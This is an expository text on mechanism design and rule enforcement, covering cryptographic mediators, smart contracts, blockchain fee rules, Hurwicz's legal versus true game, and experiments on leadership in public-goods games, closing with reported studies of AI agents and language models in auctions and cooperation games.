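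This threat is believable because a player who dares gets 5 when the other yields. In other games, punishing a cheat also hurts the punisher, who may therefore choose not to do it. *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols* presents a version that avoids such empty threats for some of the outcomes a mediator can achieve. But *Limits on the Power of Cryptographic Cheap Talk*, by Hubáček, Nielsen and Rosen, shows that in some two-player games, no cryptographic protocol can replace the mediator without empty threats.

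### Deposits instead of secrecy

Players who can put money at stake don't need private recommendations. *On Cryptographic Cheap Talk with Smart Contracts* (Hubáček and Yeo, 2026) replaces the mediator with a smart contract, a program that can hold money and pay it out automatically. The program runs on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers copy and check. Both players pay in a deposit, and the contract publicly announces a move for each. After playing, each reports whether the other complied. If neither complains, the contract returns the deposits. If only one complains, it destroys the other's deposit, and if both complain, it destroys both.

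Each deposit is 1 more than the difference between the player's highest payoff in the game and the lowest payoff the contract might assign them. For the three plans in Chicken, that is 5 − 1 + 1 = 5. A player who dares when both should yield gains 1 but loses the deposit of 5. The contract could therefore always tell both players to yield, which gives each 4. A mediator without deposits can't achieve this, because a player who was sure the other would yield would dare.

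The contract can't observe what happens in the game, so it depends on the players' reports. It can secure only outcomes that the players couldn't both improve on, because otherwise they would agree to play something else and report no violation. A player who complains falsely loses nothing if the other reports honestly. Anna could therefore threaten to complain unless Ben pays her, and could use a second smart contract to make the threat binding. Hubáček and Yeo argue that a single game is safe from this if both players get the same payoff. Their argument assumes that a court can identify and punish extortionists, so their approach still needs an outside legal system even though it removes the mediator from the game.

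### Sharing out the calculation

In a large group, the operator may also need help with the computation. Volunteers for SETI@home, which searched radio signals for evidence of extraterrestrial life, ran calculations on their own computers and earned points on a public leader board. Shneidman (2008) reports in *Rationally Motivated Failure in Distributed Systems* that some users altered the software to submit junk as finished work, and that the altered version spread to other users.

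A correct program is therefore not enough if the people running it can replace it. Shneidman and Parkes (2004), in *Specification faithfulness in networks with rational nodes*, raised this problem for computer networks. In a companion paper, Parkes and Shneidman (2004), in *Distributed Implementations of Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanisms*, defined a faithful implementation as one in which every agent does best to run the intended program if the others do. Write $s_i^*$ for agent *i*'s intended program, $s'_i$ for any other program it could run, and *g* for the rule that turns the programs' messages into an outcome. For every agent, every alternative program and every combination of types, a faithful implementation satisfies

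$$u_i\big(g(s_i^*(\theta_i),s_{-i}^*(\theta_{-i})),\theta_i\big)\ \ge\ u_i\big(g(s'_i,s_{-i}^*(\theta_{-i})),\theta_i\big).$$

Incentive compatibility covers only what an agent reports about its type. Faithfulness also covers how the agent calculates and whether it passes on other agents' messages unchanged.

In the footbridge example, Anna owes a VCG tax of 10, the amount that Ben and Carl together lose because the bridge goes ahead. If she calculated the tax herself, she could cheat by claiming that Ben and Carl would have built the bridge without her. Her report would then appear to do them no harm, and her tax would fall to zero.

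The solution is for each pair of neighbours to work out what they would do without the third, so Ben and Carl work out what they would do without Anna. All three can help find the best decision for the whole group. Anna wants that decision to be right because her payoff is the group's total value minus an amount she can no longer influence. Parkes and Shneidman call this division of work the partition principle. It also requires each neighbour's report to reach the centre without going through the others, because if Anna relayed Ben's and Carl's reports, she would gain by exaggerating how much they want the bridge.

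As long as Anna's tax leaves the group, Ben and Carl neither gain nor lose by calculating it correctly. Parkes and Shneidman assume that indifferent agents do as the designer intends. They admit this is awkward, because a designer has a reason to share out calculations only if they are demanding, and agents might then prefer not to do them.

A designer who can afford a deficit doesn't need to recalculate the best decision with each person left out. The centre pays each neighbour the total of the others' net values, or charges them if that total is negative, so everyone wants the best decision for the group. In the footbridge example, Anna pays 10, Ben receives 15 and Carl receives 35, which costs the centre 40 for a bridge that adds only 20.

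Another way to prevent agents from corrupting the results is to give each calculation to two agents, check it if their answers differ, and fine whoever was wrong. A designer can also avoid the problem by only asking agents about themselves. In an ascending auction, for example, bidders only say whether they are still willing to buy, so there is no shared calculation to corrupt.

*M-DPOP* (Petcu, Faltings and Parkes, 2008) applied the partition principle to problems such as scheduling meetings, where each agent cares about only a few of the decisions. Agents exchange messages with those who share an interest in a decision, and the only central body is a bank that collects the payments. Solving the problem again without each agent in turn would be slow, so the method reuses earlier results that the excluded agent couldn't have influenced. In the scheduling tests, this saved up to 87% of the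 extra work. In other tests, the saving fell to about 20% when most decisions depended on one another. The payments to the bank sometimes used up as much as 35% of the group's total gain.

Under all of these methods, honesty is no longer a dominant strategy. Under ordinary VCG, honesty is best for Anna even if Ben and Carl lie. Under these methods, it is best for her only if she expects them to run their programs correctly.

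Some calculations look harmless because they resemble an ordinary market. Tanaka, Farokhi and Langbort (2013), in *Faithful Implementations of Distributed Algorithms and Control Laws*, describe two agents who share one unit of a resource. An agent with a share *z* bears a cost of (*z* − 1)² and pays the market price for its share. A leader announces a price, each agent says how much it wants, and the leader adjusts the price until the demands add up to one. If both agents follow the program, each gets half at a price of 1, for a total cost of 3/4. But an agent that always asks for one third drives the price down to 2/3, and its total cost falls to

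$$\Big(\frac13-1\Big)^2+\frac23\cdot\frac13=\frac23.$$

A VCG-style payment removes this temptation. If each agent has to pay the other's cost instead of the market price, it bears a total of 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2 when it calculates honestly and 4/9 + 1/9 = 5/9 when it asks for one third. Tanaka and colleagues prove that when the agents' possible costs are varied enough, only payments of this form can make an efficient calculation faithful.

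### Letting the players write the incentives

Players who know one another's payoffs may not need a designer to set the payments. In 1994 Hal Varian proposed a compensation mechanism in which the players first offer payments to one another and then choose their actions.

Suppose Anna and Ben face a prisoners' dilemma in which being aggressive always raises a player's own payoff by 20 and lowers the partner's by 30. If Anna offers Ben 21 for being friendly, friendliness becomes his dominant strategy. She gains from the offer because Ben's friendliness is worth 30 to her and she pays him only 21. Ben makes her the same offer for the same reason. Both are then friendly, the two payments cancel out, and each gets 30.

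Varian also designed a version for cases such as pollution, where the harm depends on how much a factory produces. The factory's neighbour names the price that the factory pays for each unit, and the factory names the compensation that the neighbour receives for each unit. The factory pays a penalty if the two numbers differ, so it names the same number as the neighbour. The neighbour can't change its own compensation rate, so it uses the price only to influence how much the factory produces. It wants more output if the compensation exceeds the harm from another unit, and less if the compensation is below that harm. In equilibrium both numbers equal the harm from another unit, so the factory takes the full harm into account.

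These schemes limit what the players can promise. Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie (2005) asked what happens if players can make any binding promise of payments that depend on everyone's actions. Suppose aggression against a friendly partner yields 56 instead of 50, and Anna and Ben offer each other 27 for friendliness. If both offers stand, each gets 30. But Anna can do better by replacing her offer with two promises: to return Ben's 27 if she is friendly, and to pay him 21 if she is aggressive and he is friendly. The first promise cancels Ben's offer, so aggression is again her dominant strategy. Ben then gets 21 by being friendly and 20 by being aggressive, so he is friendly, and Anna gets 56 − 21 = 35.

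Ben can do the same to her. Each can secure 35 by cancelling whatever the other has promised, but together they can't get more than 60. So no pair of fixed promises is an equilibrium, even though both players know all the payoffs and making promises costs nothing.

With three players, Anna can't cancel a promise that Ben makes to Carl. Jackson and Wilkie proved that three or more players can reach an efficient outcome if it gives each of them at least as much as some Nash equilibrium of the original game. That Nash equilibrium is still possible, so the players may make no useful promises and end up playing it.

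Players can also bind their actions instead of their money. In Germeier's games, only the leader commits to a response. *A Commitment Folk Theorem* (2010), by Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet, lets both players commit to responses at the same time. Circular responses can be impossible to carry out. For example, if two shops each promise to charge 1 less than the other, no pair of prices fulfils both promises.

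The four economists avoid this by having each player choose from a fixed list of commitments, each of which depends on the commitment the other player has chosen. In the prisoners' dilemma with a payoff of 50 for aggression, Anna chooses "be friendly if Ben has chosen commitment B, and aggressive otherwise". Commitment B has Ben be friendly if Anna has chosen that commitment. If Ben chose anything else, Anna would be aggressive and he would get at most 20, so he chooses B and both get 30.

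In any two-player game, commitments like these can produce every feasible combination of payoffs that gives each player at least what the other can't prevent them from getting. In the prisoners' dilemma, that minimum is 20, so the possible results include 30 each, 20 each, and 36 for Anna with 21 for Ben. Conditional commitments remove the conflict of interest, but the players still have to agree on an outcome. They must also be able to see and trust each other's commitments. Schlegel and Sun note that this is difficult with computer programs when a player can't fully inspect the other's code, or when the other could change it after the inspection.

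### Selling space on a blockchain

Blockchains have to run auctions without a trusted auctioneer. They add transactions to the ledger in batches called blocks, which have limited space. Each block may come from a different computer, whose owner, the block producer, decides which transactions to include. The other computers reject a block that breaks the published rules, but they can't detect fake bids or secret payments to the producer.

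Suppose a block has room for two transactions, and three users value a place at 10, 8 and 5. If the two highest bidders each pay the third-highest bid, the block producer can add a fake bid of 7 and collect 7 from each instead of 5, as a cheating auctioneer can in a second-price auction. If the winners pay their own bids, users have to guess how low they can safely bid.

Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, adopted a different rule in 2021. The system sets a base fee for each block according to how full earlier blocks were, and destroys the fee once it is paid. Users can add a tip for the producer. If the base fee is 6, only the users with values of 10 and 8 want a place, and both get one. The producer can't gain by inventing transactions, because each would cost 6. Destroying the fee also prevents secret discounts. If the producer kept it, a user who valued a place at 5 could pay the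 fee of 6 and secretly get 2 back from the producer.

The rule works less well when demand rises suddenly. If the base fee is only 4, all three users want the two places. They then compete through tips, and since winners pay the tip they offer, users again have to guess what others will offer. Choosing the winners by lot would let users be honest without risk, but the producer could secretly sell a guaranteed place. Charging winners the highest losing tip would bring back fake bids.

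Tim Roughgarden, who also studied Stackelberg routing, set out three requirements for such rules in 2021. Users should do best by bidding honestly, producers should do best by following the rules, and the two sides together should gain nothing from a private deal at the system's expense. In 2024 Hao Chung, Roughgarden and Elaine Shi proved that when more users want places than a block can hold, no rule based on honest bidding meets all three requirements, even if it uses randomness.

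Chung and Shi had already shown that a stricter protection against collusion leaves the producer with no income from fees, even when there is room for everyone. This happens whenever honest bidding is a dominant strategy and a producer and one user can never gain by colluding, even at other users' expense. The system must then pay producers in some other way, for example with newly created money.

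### Proving that secret rules are fair

A public set of rules can reveal more than the designer would like. For example, competitors may be able to infer a seller's costs from her reserve price. She could give the rules to a trusted mediator, but he would have to keep them secret, perhaps for years. In *Zero-Knowledge Mechanisms* (2023), Ran Canetti, Amos Fiat and Yannai Gonczarowski show how a designer can commit to rules without disclosing them or using a mediator.

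Suppose a seller wants to offer an item for 50 and reveal the price only if the item sells. She publishes an encrypted price that she can't later change, with a zero-knowledge proof that the encrypted message contains a fixed price. The buyer then reports what the item is worth to him. If he reports 50 or more, he buys it for 50. Otherwise, the seller proves that the hidden price is higher than his report, and he learns nothing else about it. He can safely report his true value because his report affects only whether he buys, not the price. The same approach works for any mechanism, since the designer can prove that the hidden rules are incentive compatible and that they lead to the announced outcome.

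Such a proof shows that the designer calculated the outcome correctly from the messages, but not that a rival bid came from a real bidder or that the seller will deliver the item.

Secure hardware can also replace a trusted intermediary when a buyer wants to inspect information before paying for it. The difficulty is that the buyer no longer needs to pay after seeing the information. Schlegel and Sun (2025) propose that the buyer use an AI agent running on hardware that outsiders can check. The agent inspects the information and deletes it if there is no sale. They cite tests in which running language models securely on recent Nvidia chips reduced performance by less than 7%.

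### The legal game and the true game

Cryptography can show that someone broke a rule, but somebody still has to punish them. In his Nobel lecture, Hurwicz rejected the assumption, which economists sometimes make, that a Nash equilibrium solves this problem by itself because no player gains by departing from it.

He distinguished between the legal game, which contains only the choices that the rules permit, and the true game, which contains everything the players can do. In the legal game of the footbridge, Anna can report any value and then pays the tax the rules require. In the true game, she can also refuse to pay, and the collector can run off with the money. In an equilibrium of the legal game, no player can do better by switching to another permitted choice, but a player might still gain by breaking the rules. The rules work if legal choices also form an equilibrium of the true game,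 so that nobody gains by breaking the rules when the others obey them.

Suppose Anna can evade her tax of 10 and an inspector catches evaders one time in four. A fine of more than 40 would deter her. But if the inspector catches her, she would pay him up to the amount of the fine not to report her. Someone therefore has to watch the inspector, and someone else has to watch that person. Hurwicz took the title of his lecture from the Roman poet Juvenal's question about who will guard the guardians.

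Hurwicz thought this chain could end in several ways. Sometimes no guard is needed, as when a device slashes the tyres of drivers who leave a car park by the wrong exit. The chain can also end with people he called intervenors, who want the rules to work and have the power or standing to discipline others. Voters can remove officials who tolerate corruption. Guards can also watch one another in a circle, where the first guards the treasure and watches the third, the second watches the first, and the third watches the second. The circle works only if being watched keeps a guard honest, and the three could still agree to share the treasure.

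Self-interest can be enough to make officials enforce rules. Hurwicz describes an agency whose members took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors. Senior judicial officials eventually set up a sting operation, probably because it would advance their careers and protect them from blame. But he thought some rules, such as Prohibition, were unenforceable.

### Neighbours as guards

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that enforce rules among themselves. Hurwicz cites her work with James Walker and Roy Gardner as a reply to Thomas Hobbes, who thought agreements need a sovereign to enforce them.

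In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom describes farmers in Spain who take turns drawing water from a canal. The farmer waiting for his turn makes sure the one before him doesn't run over, and the farmer drawing water makes sure the next one doesn't start early. By guarding his own water, each farmer enforces the rule for everyone with almost no extra effort. In the lasting systems she studied, penalties usually started small and grew with repeated offences, and any paid guards answered to the users.

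This works best when people can see what their neighbours do and will have to deal with them again. Punishing someone can still be unpleasant, and each neighbour may hope that another will do it. The threat of punishment is more credible if carrying it out is an equilibrium, as when stag hunt players respond to a betrayal by no longer expecting friendliness.

### Officials and the leader who pays them

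Large states need officials, and ordinary neighbours can't easily watch them. In a lecture in Hurwicz's honour, Myerson (2009) argued that only the promise of large future rewards can deter high officials from abusing their power, and that the leader must be credibly committed to delivering those rewards.

Suppose a governor can steal 100, and the leader catches and dismisses him half the time. If the governor can hide the money or flee, the leader can punish him only by withholding a future reward *R*. Honesty is then worth *R* to him, while stealing is worth 100 + *R*/2, so the reward must be at least 200 to keep him honest. It must be larger if the leader is less likely to catch him.

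The leader now owes the governor 200 and could avoid paying by dismissing him on a false charge. A governor who expects this will steal while he can. In a 2008 article on autocrats, Myerson argued that a leader can solve this problem by gathering his supporters in a court that has the power to bring him down. If the leader cheats one of them, the others learn of it and stop trusting his promises. An absolute ruler can recruit less support because nobody can hold him to his promises.

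Enforcement then depends on what the supporters expect of one another. Each will abandon a leader who cheats only if he thinks the others will too, so they are playing a kind of stag hunt. In his lecture, Myerson proposes a test for rules that depend on such expectations. If a player expects everyone else to make only permitted choices, all of that player's best choices should also be permitted. In the stag hunt, both mutual friendliness and mutual aggression pass this test.

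## What have experiments with people and AI agents found?

In theory, a leader who commits to being friendly in a prisoners' dilemma achieves nothing, because the followers still do best to be aggressive. Real followers are often more generous. Experimenters usually study them with a public-goods game, which extends the prisoners' dilemma to larger groups. Each player receives *e* tokens, puts some number *c* of them into a common pool and keeps the rest. Player *i* ends up with

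$$\pi_i=e-c_i+q\sum_{j}c_j.$$

The return *q* is less than 1, so a selfish player contributes nothing. But with *n* players, *nq* is more than 1, so the group does best if everyone contributes everything.

### Leading by example

*Leading by example with and without exclusion power in voluntary contribution experiments* (Güth, Levati, Sutter and van der Heijden, 2007) reports an experiment in which one player contributed before the others. Each group had four members, who each received 25 tokens in each of 16 rounds, and *q* was 0.4. A player therefore earned 25 in a round if nobody contributed and 40 if everyone contributed everything.

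Groups with a leader contributed more than groups whose members all chose at once, and they contributed even more if the leader could exclude members. Whether the same person always led or the members took turns made no significant difference. But when groups could decide whether to have a leader, only a minority managed to install one. Rivas and Sutter found that groups whose leader contributed last did no better than groups without a leader, so a leader's contribution has to come first to have an effect.

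Not every experiment has found a benefit from having a leader, but *Leading-by-Example* (Eisenkopf and Kölpin, 2021) found one on average. It pooled the original data from 11 experiments, covering 179 groups without a leader and 190 with a leader chosen at random. Having a leader raised average contributions by 11 to 13 percentage points of the tokens available. When three more experiments that had no leaderless groups were added, leaders contributed 60% of their tokens on average and followers 48%. Since everyone receives the same return from the pool, leaders earned less than their followers.

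A leader can still gain by contributing more. For each extra token from the leader, a follower contributed about 0.7 more. In Levati's game, the three followers would therefore add 2.1 tokens in response to an extra token from the leader. The pool would grow by 3.1 and return 1.24 to each player, for a net gain of 0.24 for the leader and 0.54 for each follower. This assumes that the followers were responding to the leader's latest choice, but some of the link between their contributions may come from earlier rounds, in which they had all adapted to one another.

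Leaders had less influence in larger groups. Eisenkopf and Kölpin's estimates imply that a leader raises contributions by about 17 points in groups of three, 11 in groups of four and almost nothing in groups of six. The last figure is rough because only two experiments used groups of six. Contributions fell by about 0.9 points a round without a leader and 0.4 with one, but that difference is no longer statistically significant if one experiment is left out.

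### Leaders who know more than their followers

Followers may copy a leader out of fairness, or because they think she knows something they don't. *Leading-by-example and signaling in voluntary contribution games* (Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund, 2007) reports an experiment that separated the two explanations, with 192 students at the University of Nottingham. The students played 18 rounds in pairs, changing partners each round. Each player could take 40 pence or contribute. A contribution paid both players the same amount, which was equally likely to be 0, 30 or 60 pence.

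When the return is 30, contributing costs the contributor 10 pence but gives the pair 60 instead of 40. Suppose only the leader knows the return. A follower who can't see her choice expects a return of 30 on average, so he keeps the 40 pence. If he sees her contribute, he can infer that the return is 30 or 60, which averages 45, so contributing is worthwhile for him. She expects him to copy her, so she does better by contributing even when the return is 30, because she then gets 60 pence instead of 40.

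The students behaved much as this reasoning predicts. The table gives the results for a return of 30, along with the average number of contributions per session.

| Who knows the return | Follower sees leader's choice | Leaders contributing at 30 | Followers contributing at 30 | All contributions, out of 216 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader only | No | 15% | 29% | 77 |
| Leader only | Yes | 75% | 64% | 117 |
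| Both | No | 16% | 27% | 87 |
| Both | Yes | 27% | 9% | 81 |

When only the leader knew the return, letting the follower see her choice raised contributions by about half and earnings from 78% to 91% of the maximum. When both knew the return, letting the follower see the choice had no significant effect on total contributions or earnings. Followers reciprocated to some extent. At a return of 30, a third of them contributed if the leader had, and none did if she had not. But a leader who gives up 10 pence for a one-in-three chance of gaining 30 only breaks even on average, and most leaders did not contribute at that return.

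This seems to conflict with the pooled results, in which leaders raised contributions even though everyone usually knew the returns. One likely reason is that Eisenkopf and Kölpin included only experiments in which groups stayed together. A leader has more to gain from setting an example when her followers will remember it than when she will have a new partner in the next round.

### A leader who divides the proceeds

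A leader has more influence if she controls what the others earn. *Hierarchy, Opportunism in Teams* (van der Heijden, Potters and Sefton, 2008) compared such a leader with a fixed rule in the same game. Eighty students at Tilburg University played 15 rounds in 20 teams of four. Each member either worked or took 120 points for shirking. If *k* members worked, the team produced 60*k*² points, so it produced 960 if all four worked and 540 if three did.

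In ten teams, a rule divided the output equally. If the other three members worked, a member got 240 by working and 255 (135 + 120) by shirking. Shirking was the dominant strategy under this rule. In the other ten teams, one member saw who had worked and divided the output as she liked. She couldn't commit to a division beforehand, so in theory she would keep everything, and the others would foresee this and shirk.

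| | Equal shares | Leader divides output |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of members working | 1.75 | 3.03 |
| Rounds in which all four worked | 19% | 63% |
| Team earnings, as share of maximum | 61% | 83% |
| Average earnings of ordinary members | 146 | 186 |
| Average earnings of leader | – | 239 |

For most of the experiment, seven of the ten leaders divided the output equally among those who had worked and gave shirkers nothing. Under this policy, each worker gets 60*k*, where *k* is the number of workers, so a worker gets 240 if all four work, 180 if three do and 60 if nobody else does. Shirking always yields 120. The policy therefore turns a conflict of interest into a stag hunt, in which working is the best response if the others work and shirking is the best response if they don't.

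The members had to trust the leader as well as one another. In three teams, the leader didn't divide the first round's output equally among the workers, and all three teams produced less in the second round. From the third round on, two of these teams earned no more than predicted for selfish players, while the other recovered after its leader began dividing the output equally. Six of the eight leaders who had encouraged work by rewarding it took all the output for themselves in some round before the end. Only two seem to have valued fairness for its own sake. For the others, the prospect of further rounds had temporarily taken the place of commitment.

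The experiment fairly tests a leader against equal sharing, but not against a well-designed rule, because equal sharing isn't incentive compatible. An automatic rule could have divided the output among the workers as the successful leaders did, and no leader would have kept everything in the last round. The rule would need information about who had worked, which the leaders had.

### Rules that reward contributions

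Josef Falkinger, Ernst Fehr, Simon Gächter and Rudolf Winter-Ebmer (2000) tested a rule that makes contributing worthwhile without a leader. It compares each player's contribution with the average of the others' contributions. Player *i* receives

$$t_i=\beta\left(c_i-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i}c_j\right),$$

which is a subsidy if the player contributes more than the others and a tax if the player contributes less. The payments always add up to zero.

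In Levati's game, each token put in the pool returns 0.4 to its contributor. If β is 0.7, the contributor also receives a transfer of 0.7 per token, for a total of 1.1, so contributing everything becomes a dominant strategy. If everybody does so, no transfers are made. The designer has to see the contributions and know that the return is at least 0.3, but doesn't need a prior over the players' types.

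Falkinger and colleagues tested the rule in several versions of the public-goods game, most of which had an equilibrium where players contribute only part of their endowment. Introducing the rule immediately moved contributions much closer to the efficient level, and the Nash equilibrium predicted behaviour fairly well. Unlike the effect of leading by example, this shift doesn't depend on generosity. However, the two results come from different games, so they can't be compared exactly.

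A rule with an efficient equilibrium can still fail if people don't reach the equilibrium. Theodore Groves and John Ledyard proposed such a rule for public goods in 1977. Each of *n* people names an amount $m_i$ to add to the total *X*, which may be negative. If each unit costs *c*, person *i* pays

$$\frac{c}{n}X+\frac{\gamma}{2}\left[\frac{n-1}{n}\big(m_i-\mu_{-i}\big)^2-\sigma^2_{-i}\right],$$

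where $\mu_{-i}$ and $\sigma^2_{-i}$ are the average and the sample variance of the others' requests. Everybody pays an equal share of the cost and a penalty for departing from the others' average. The last term returns the penalties to the group, and person *i* can't influence it.

Each person asks for more until the benefit of another unit, $v_i'(X)$, equals what it adds to their payment:

$$v_i'(X)=\frac{c}{n}+\gamma\,\frac{n-1}{n}\,(m_i-\mu_{-i}).$$

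The differences between each person's request and the average of the others' requests add up to zero, so adding these equations for all *n* people gives a total benefit of *c* from the last unit, which is the condition for an efficient amount. This is true for any positive γ, so in theory the size of the penalty doesn't matter.

Yan Chen and Charles Plott (1996) found that groups quickly reached the equilibrium and stayed there when the penalty was large, but didn't settle on it when the penalty was small. Chen and Fang-Fang Tang confirmed this in 1998 with groups of five who played for 100 rounds.

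A simple model shows why. Suppose five people each respond to the others' latest requests, and each person's benefit from another unit falls by 1 as the total rises by 1. If γ is 0.5 and the total starts 1 above the equilibrium, the next total is about 2.6 below it because everyone cuts back at once, and the one after that is about 6.6 above it. If γ is 5, the group reaches the equilibrium total in the next round. If γ is 25, the group approaches it steadily, closing about a quarter of the gap each round. This game is supermodular when γ is at least 5.

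The compensation mechanism, in which players offer to pay each other for cooperating, has had more modest success. James Andreoni and Hal Varian tested it in 1999 on a prisoners' dilemma with unequal payoffs. Cooperation roughly doubled, to about half of all choices, although in theory everybody should have cooperated. Andreoni and Varian found some evidence that participants' taste for cooperation and equality affected how they responded to the payments.

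A later test by Gary Charness, Guillaume Fréchette and Cheng-Zhong Qin, *Endogenous Transfers in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, used games in which the payments that support cooperation in equilibrium don't make it a dominant strategy. Suppose two friendly players get 40 each, two aggressive players get 20 each, and an aggressive player facing a friendly one gets 50 and leaves the other with nothing. If each promises to pay the other 15 for being friendly, a player does better being friendly to a friendly opponent, with 40 instead of 35, but still does better being aggressive to an aggressive one, with 20 instead of 15. The payments remove the conflict of interest but leave a coordination problem. In the experiment, cooperation rose from under a fifth of choices to roughly half.

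### When the obstacle is mistrust

In a pure coordination game, a leader may only need to talk. Brandts and Cooper (2005), in *It's What You Say Not What You Pay*, tested this in 86 experimental firms, most of them with a student as manager and four others as employees. (The published version appeared in 2007.) Each employee chose an effort of 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 hours, but the firm's output depended on whoever worked least. An employee who worked *E* hours earned

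$$200-5E+B\times\text{(lowest effort in the firm)},$$

where *B* was a bonus rate. When *B* is above 5, it is an equilibrium for all four to choose the same effort, whatever its level, and they all earn most at 40.

For the first ten rounds, *B* was 6 and the manager could only watch. An employee who raised his effort from 0 to 10 would lose 50 if any of the other three stayed at 0, and gain 10 if they all raised theirs too. It was therefore worth trying only if he thought there was at least a five-sixths chance that all three would join him. By the tenth round, the lowest effort was 0 in 77 of the 86 firms.

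The managers then took over for up to 20 rounds and could set *B* anywhere from 6 to 15. Some could also write to their employees, and in some firms the employees could write back, but none of the messages were binding.

| Messages | Firms | Average bonus rate | Lowest effort, Cleveland | Lowest effort, Barcelona | Lowest effort, all firms | Manager's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
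| None | 28 | 9.3 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 183 |
| From manager only | 27 | 9.3 | 15.4 | 4.9 | 12.7 | 376 |
| Both ways | 21 | 9.9 | 28.0 | 16.9 | 20.1 | 446 |

In the remaining ten firms, a computer set the bonus at 10. After adjusting for differences in effort at the end of the tenth round, Brandts and Cooper found that these firms did no better or worse than those with a human manager who couldn't send messages.

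Managers who could send messages got much more effort for nearly the same bonus. Raising the bonus rate by 1 slightly lowered a manager's estimated profit, because the extra pay cost more than the extra effort brought in. Asking for more effort was associated with about 33% higher profit in the same round, and pointing out that everyone would benefit was associated with about 19% higher profit. Employees who could reply helped most by advising the manager on what to say to the other employees.

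The overall effect of allowing messages is more certain than the estimates for particular messages, because the experimenters decided who could send messages but the managers decided what to write. Messages from the manager alone had little effect in Barcelona, where only seven firms were in that group. Brandts and Cooper attribute the difference between the cities to what the managers wrote.

The bonus was a weak tool partly because it depended on the lowest effort among the employees, so an employee who worked hard while another didn't got nothing for it. A promise to compensate such an employee would have removed the risk of working hard, as it does in the stag hunt. But the managers couldn't make this promise because they saw only the lowest effort and couldn't tell who had worked hard.

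Setting an example is less reliable than asking in this kind of game. In a weak-link experiment where one player moved first, some groups did better with a leader, but most remained inefficient despite their leaders' efforts. Whether leaders volunteered or were picked at random made no difference.

Talking is also less effective when followers disagree about where to coordinate. In *Managerial Leadership, Truth-Telling, and Efficient Coordination* (Brandts and Cooper, 2022), a manager worked with two agents who always preferred different outcomes and who knew the state of the world, which the manager did not. Advice from the manager did not raise the group's total payoff. On average, groups earned more than they would have by playing safe only when the manager chose the agents' actions and all three could chat freely. This worked because the agents rarely lied about what they knew, even though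 the rules gave them no special reason to be honest.

### AI agents

Novikov notes that since 2023, learning AI systems have both taken part in mechanisms and designed them. Gerstgrasser and colleagues studied agents trained by reinforcement learning, which learn by trial and error which actions earn the most. Besides the shopping platform, they studied a leader that learned to sell goods without knowing how much each buyer valued them. The leader offered each buyer a price in turn. When buyers could first send a short message, the leader learned to use the messages to choose its prices and the order of its offers. For every number of buyer types tested, the total value to the group was higher than under the best such rules without messages.

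In another test, two agents played a version of the video game *Space Invaders* and traded ammunition. Prices and payoffs shifted in favour of whichever agent could commit first, whether buyer or seller. Both results agree with theory and show that a leader can learn a good commitment. But training rewarded the agents only for their own payoffs, so the tests don't show how agents that behave differently would respond to that commitment.

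Language models, which learn largely from human writing, have made some of the same mistakes as people in auctions. Anand Shah, Kehang Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 auctions with OpenAI's GPT-4 models as bidders. Like people, the models bid closer to the theoretical prediction in auctions that were obviously strategy-proof. They also overpaid when an item was worth the same to everyone but nobody knew its value, because the winner tended to be the bidder who had overestimated it most. Their bids improved greatly when they were instructed to consider whether a different bid would have served them better.

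Better reasoning can make cooperation harder. David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) had language models play a repeated public-goods game where they could choose whether to join a group with rewards and punishments. Some conventional models kept cooperation high, but OpenAI's o1 models, which reason at length before answering, had much more trouble cooperating.

Emanuel Tewolde and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of making cooperation worthwhile. The more recent AI models they tested consistently chose the selfish action in social dilemmas played only once, whether or not they reasoned first. Binding contracts for payments between players worked best, along with mediators that players could let choose for them. Repeating the game helped much less when partners changed.

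GPT-4 (2023) and o1 (2024) are now several generations old. GPT-4's bidding errors are weak evidence about current models, which reason much better. But Tewolde and colleagues found that newer models also have difficulty cooperating.
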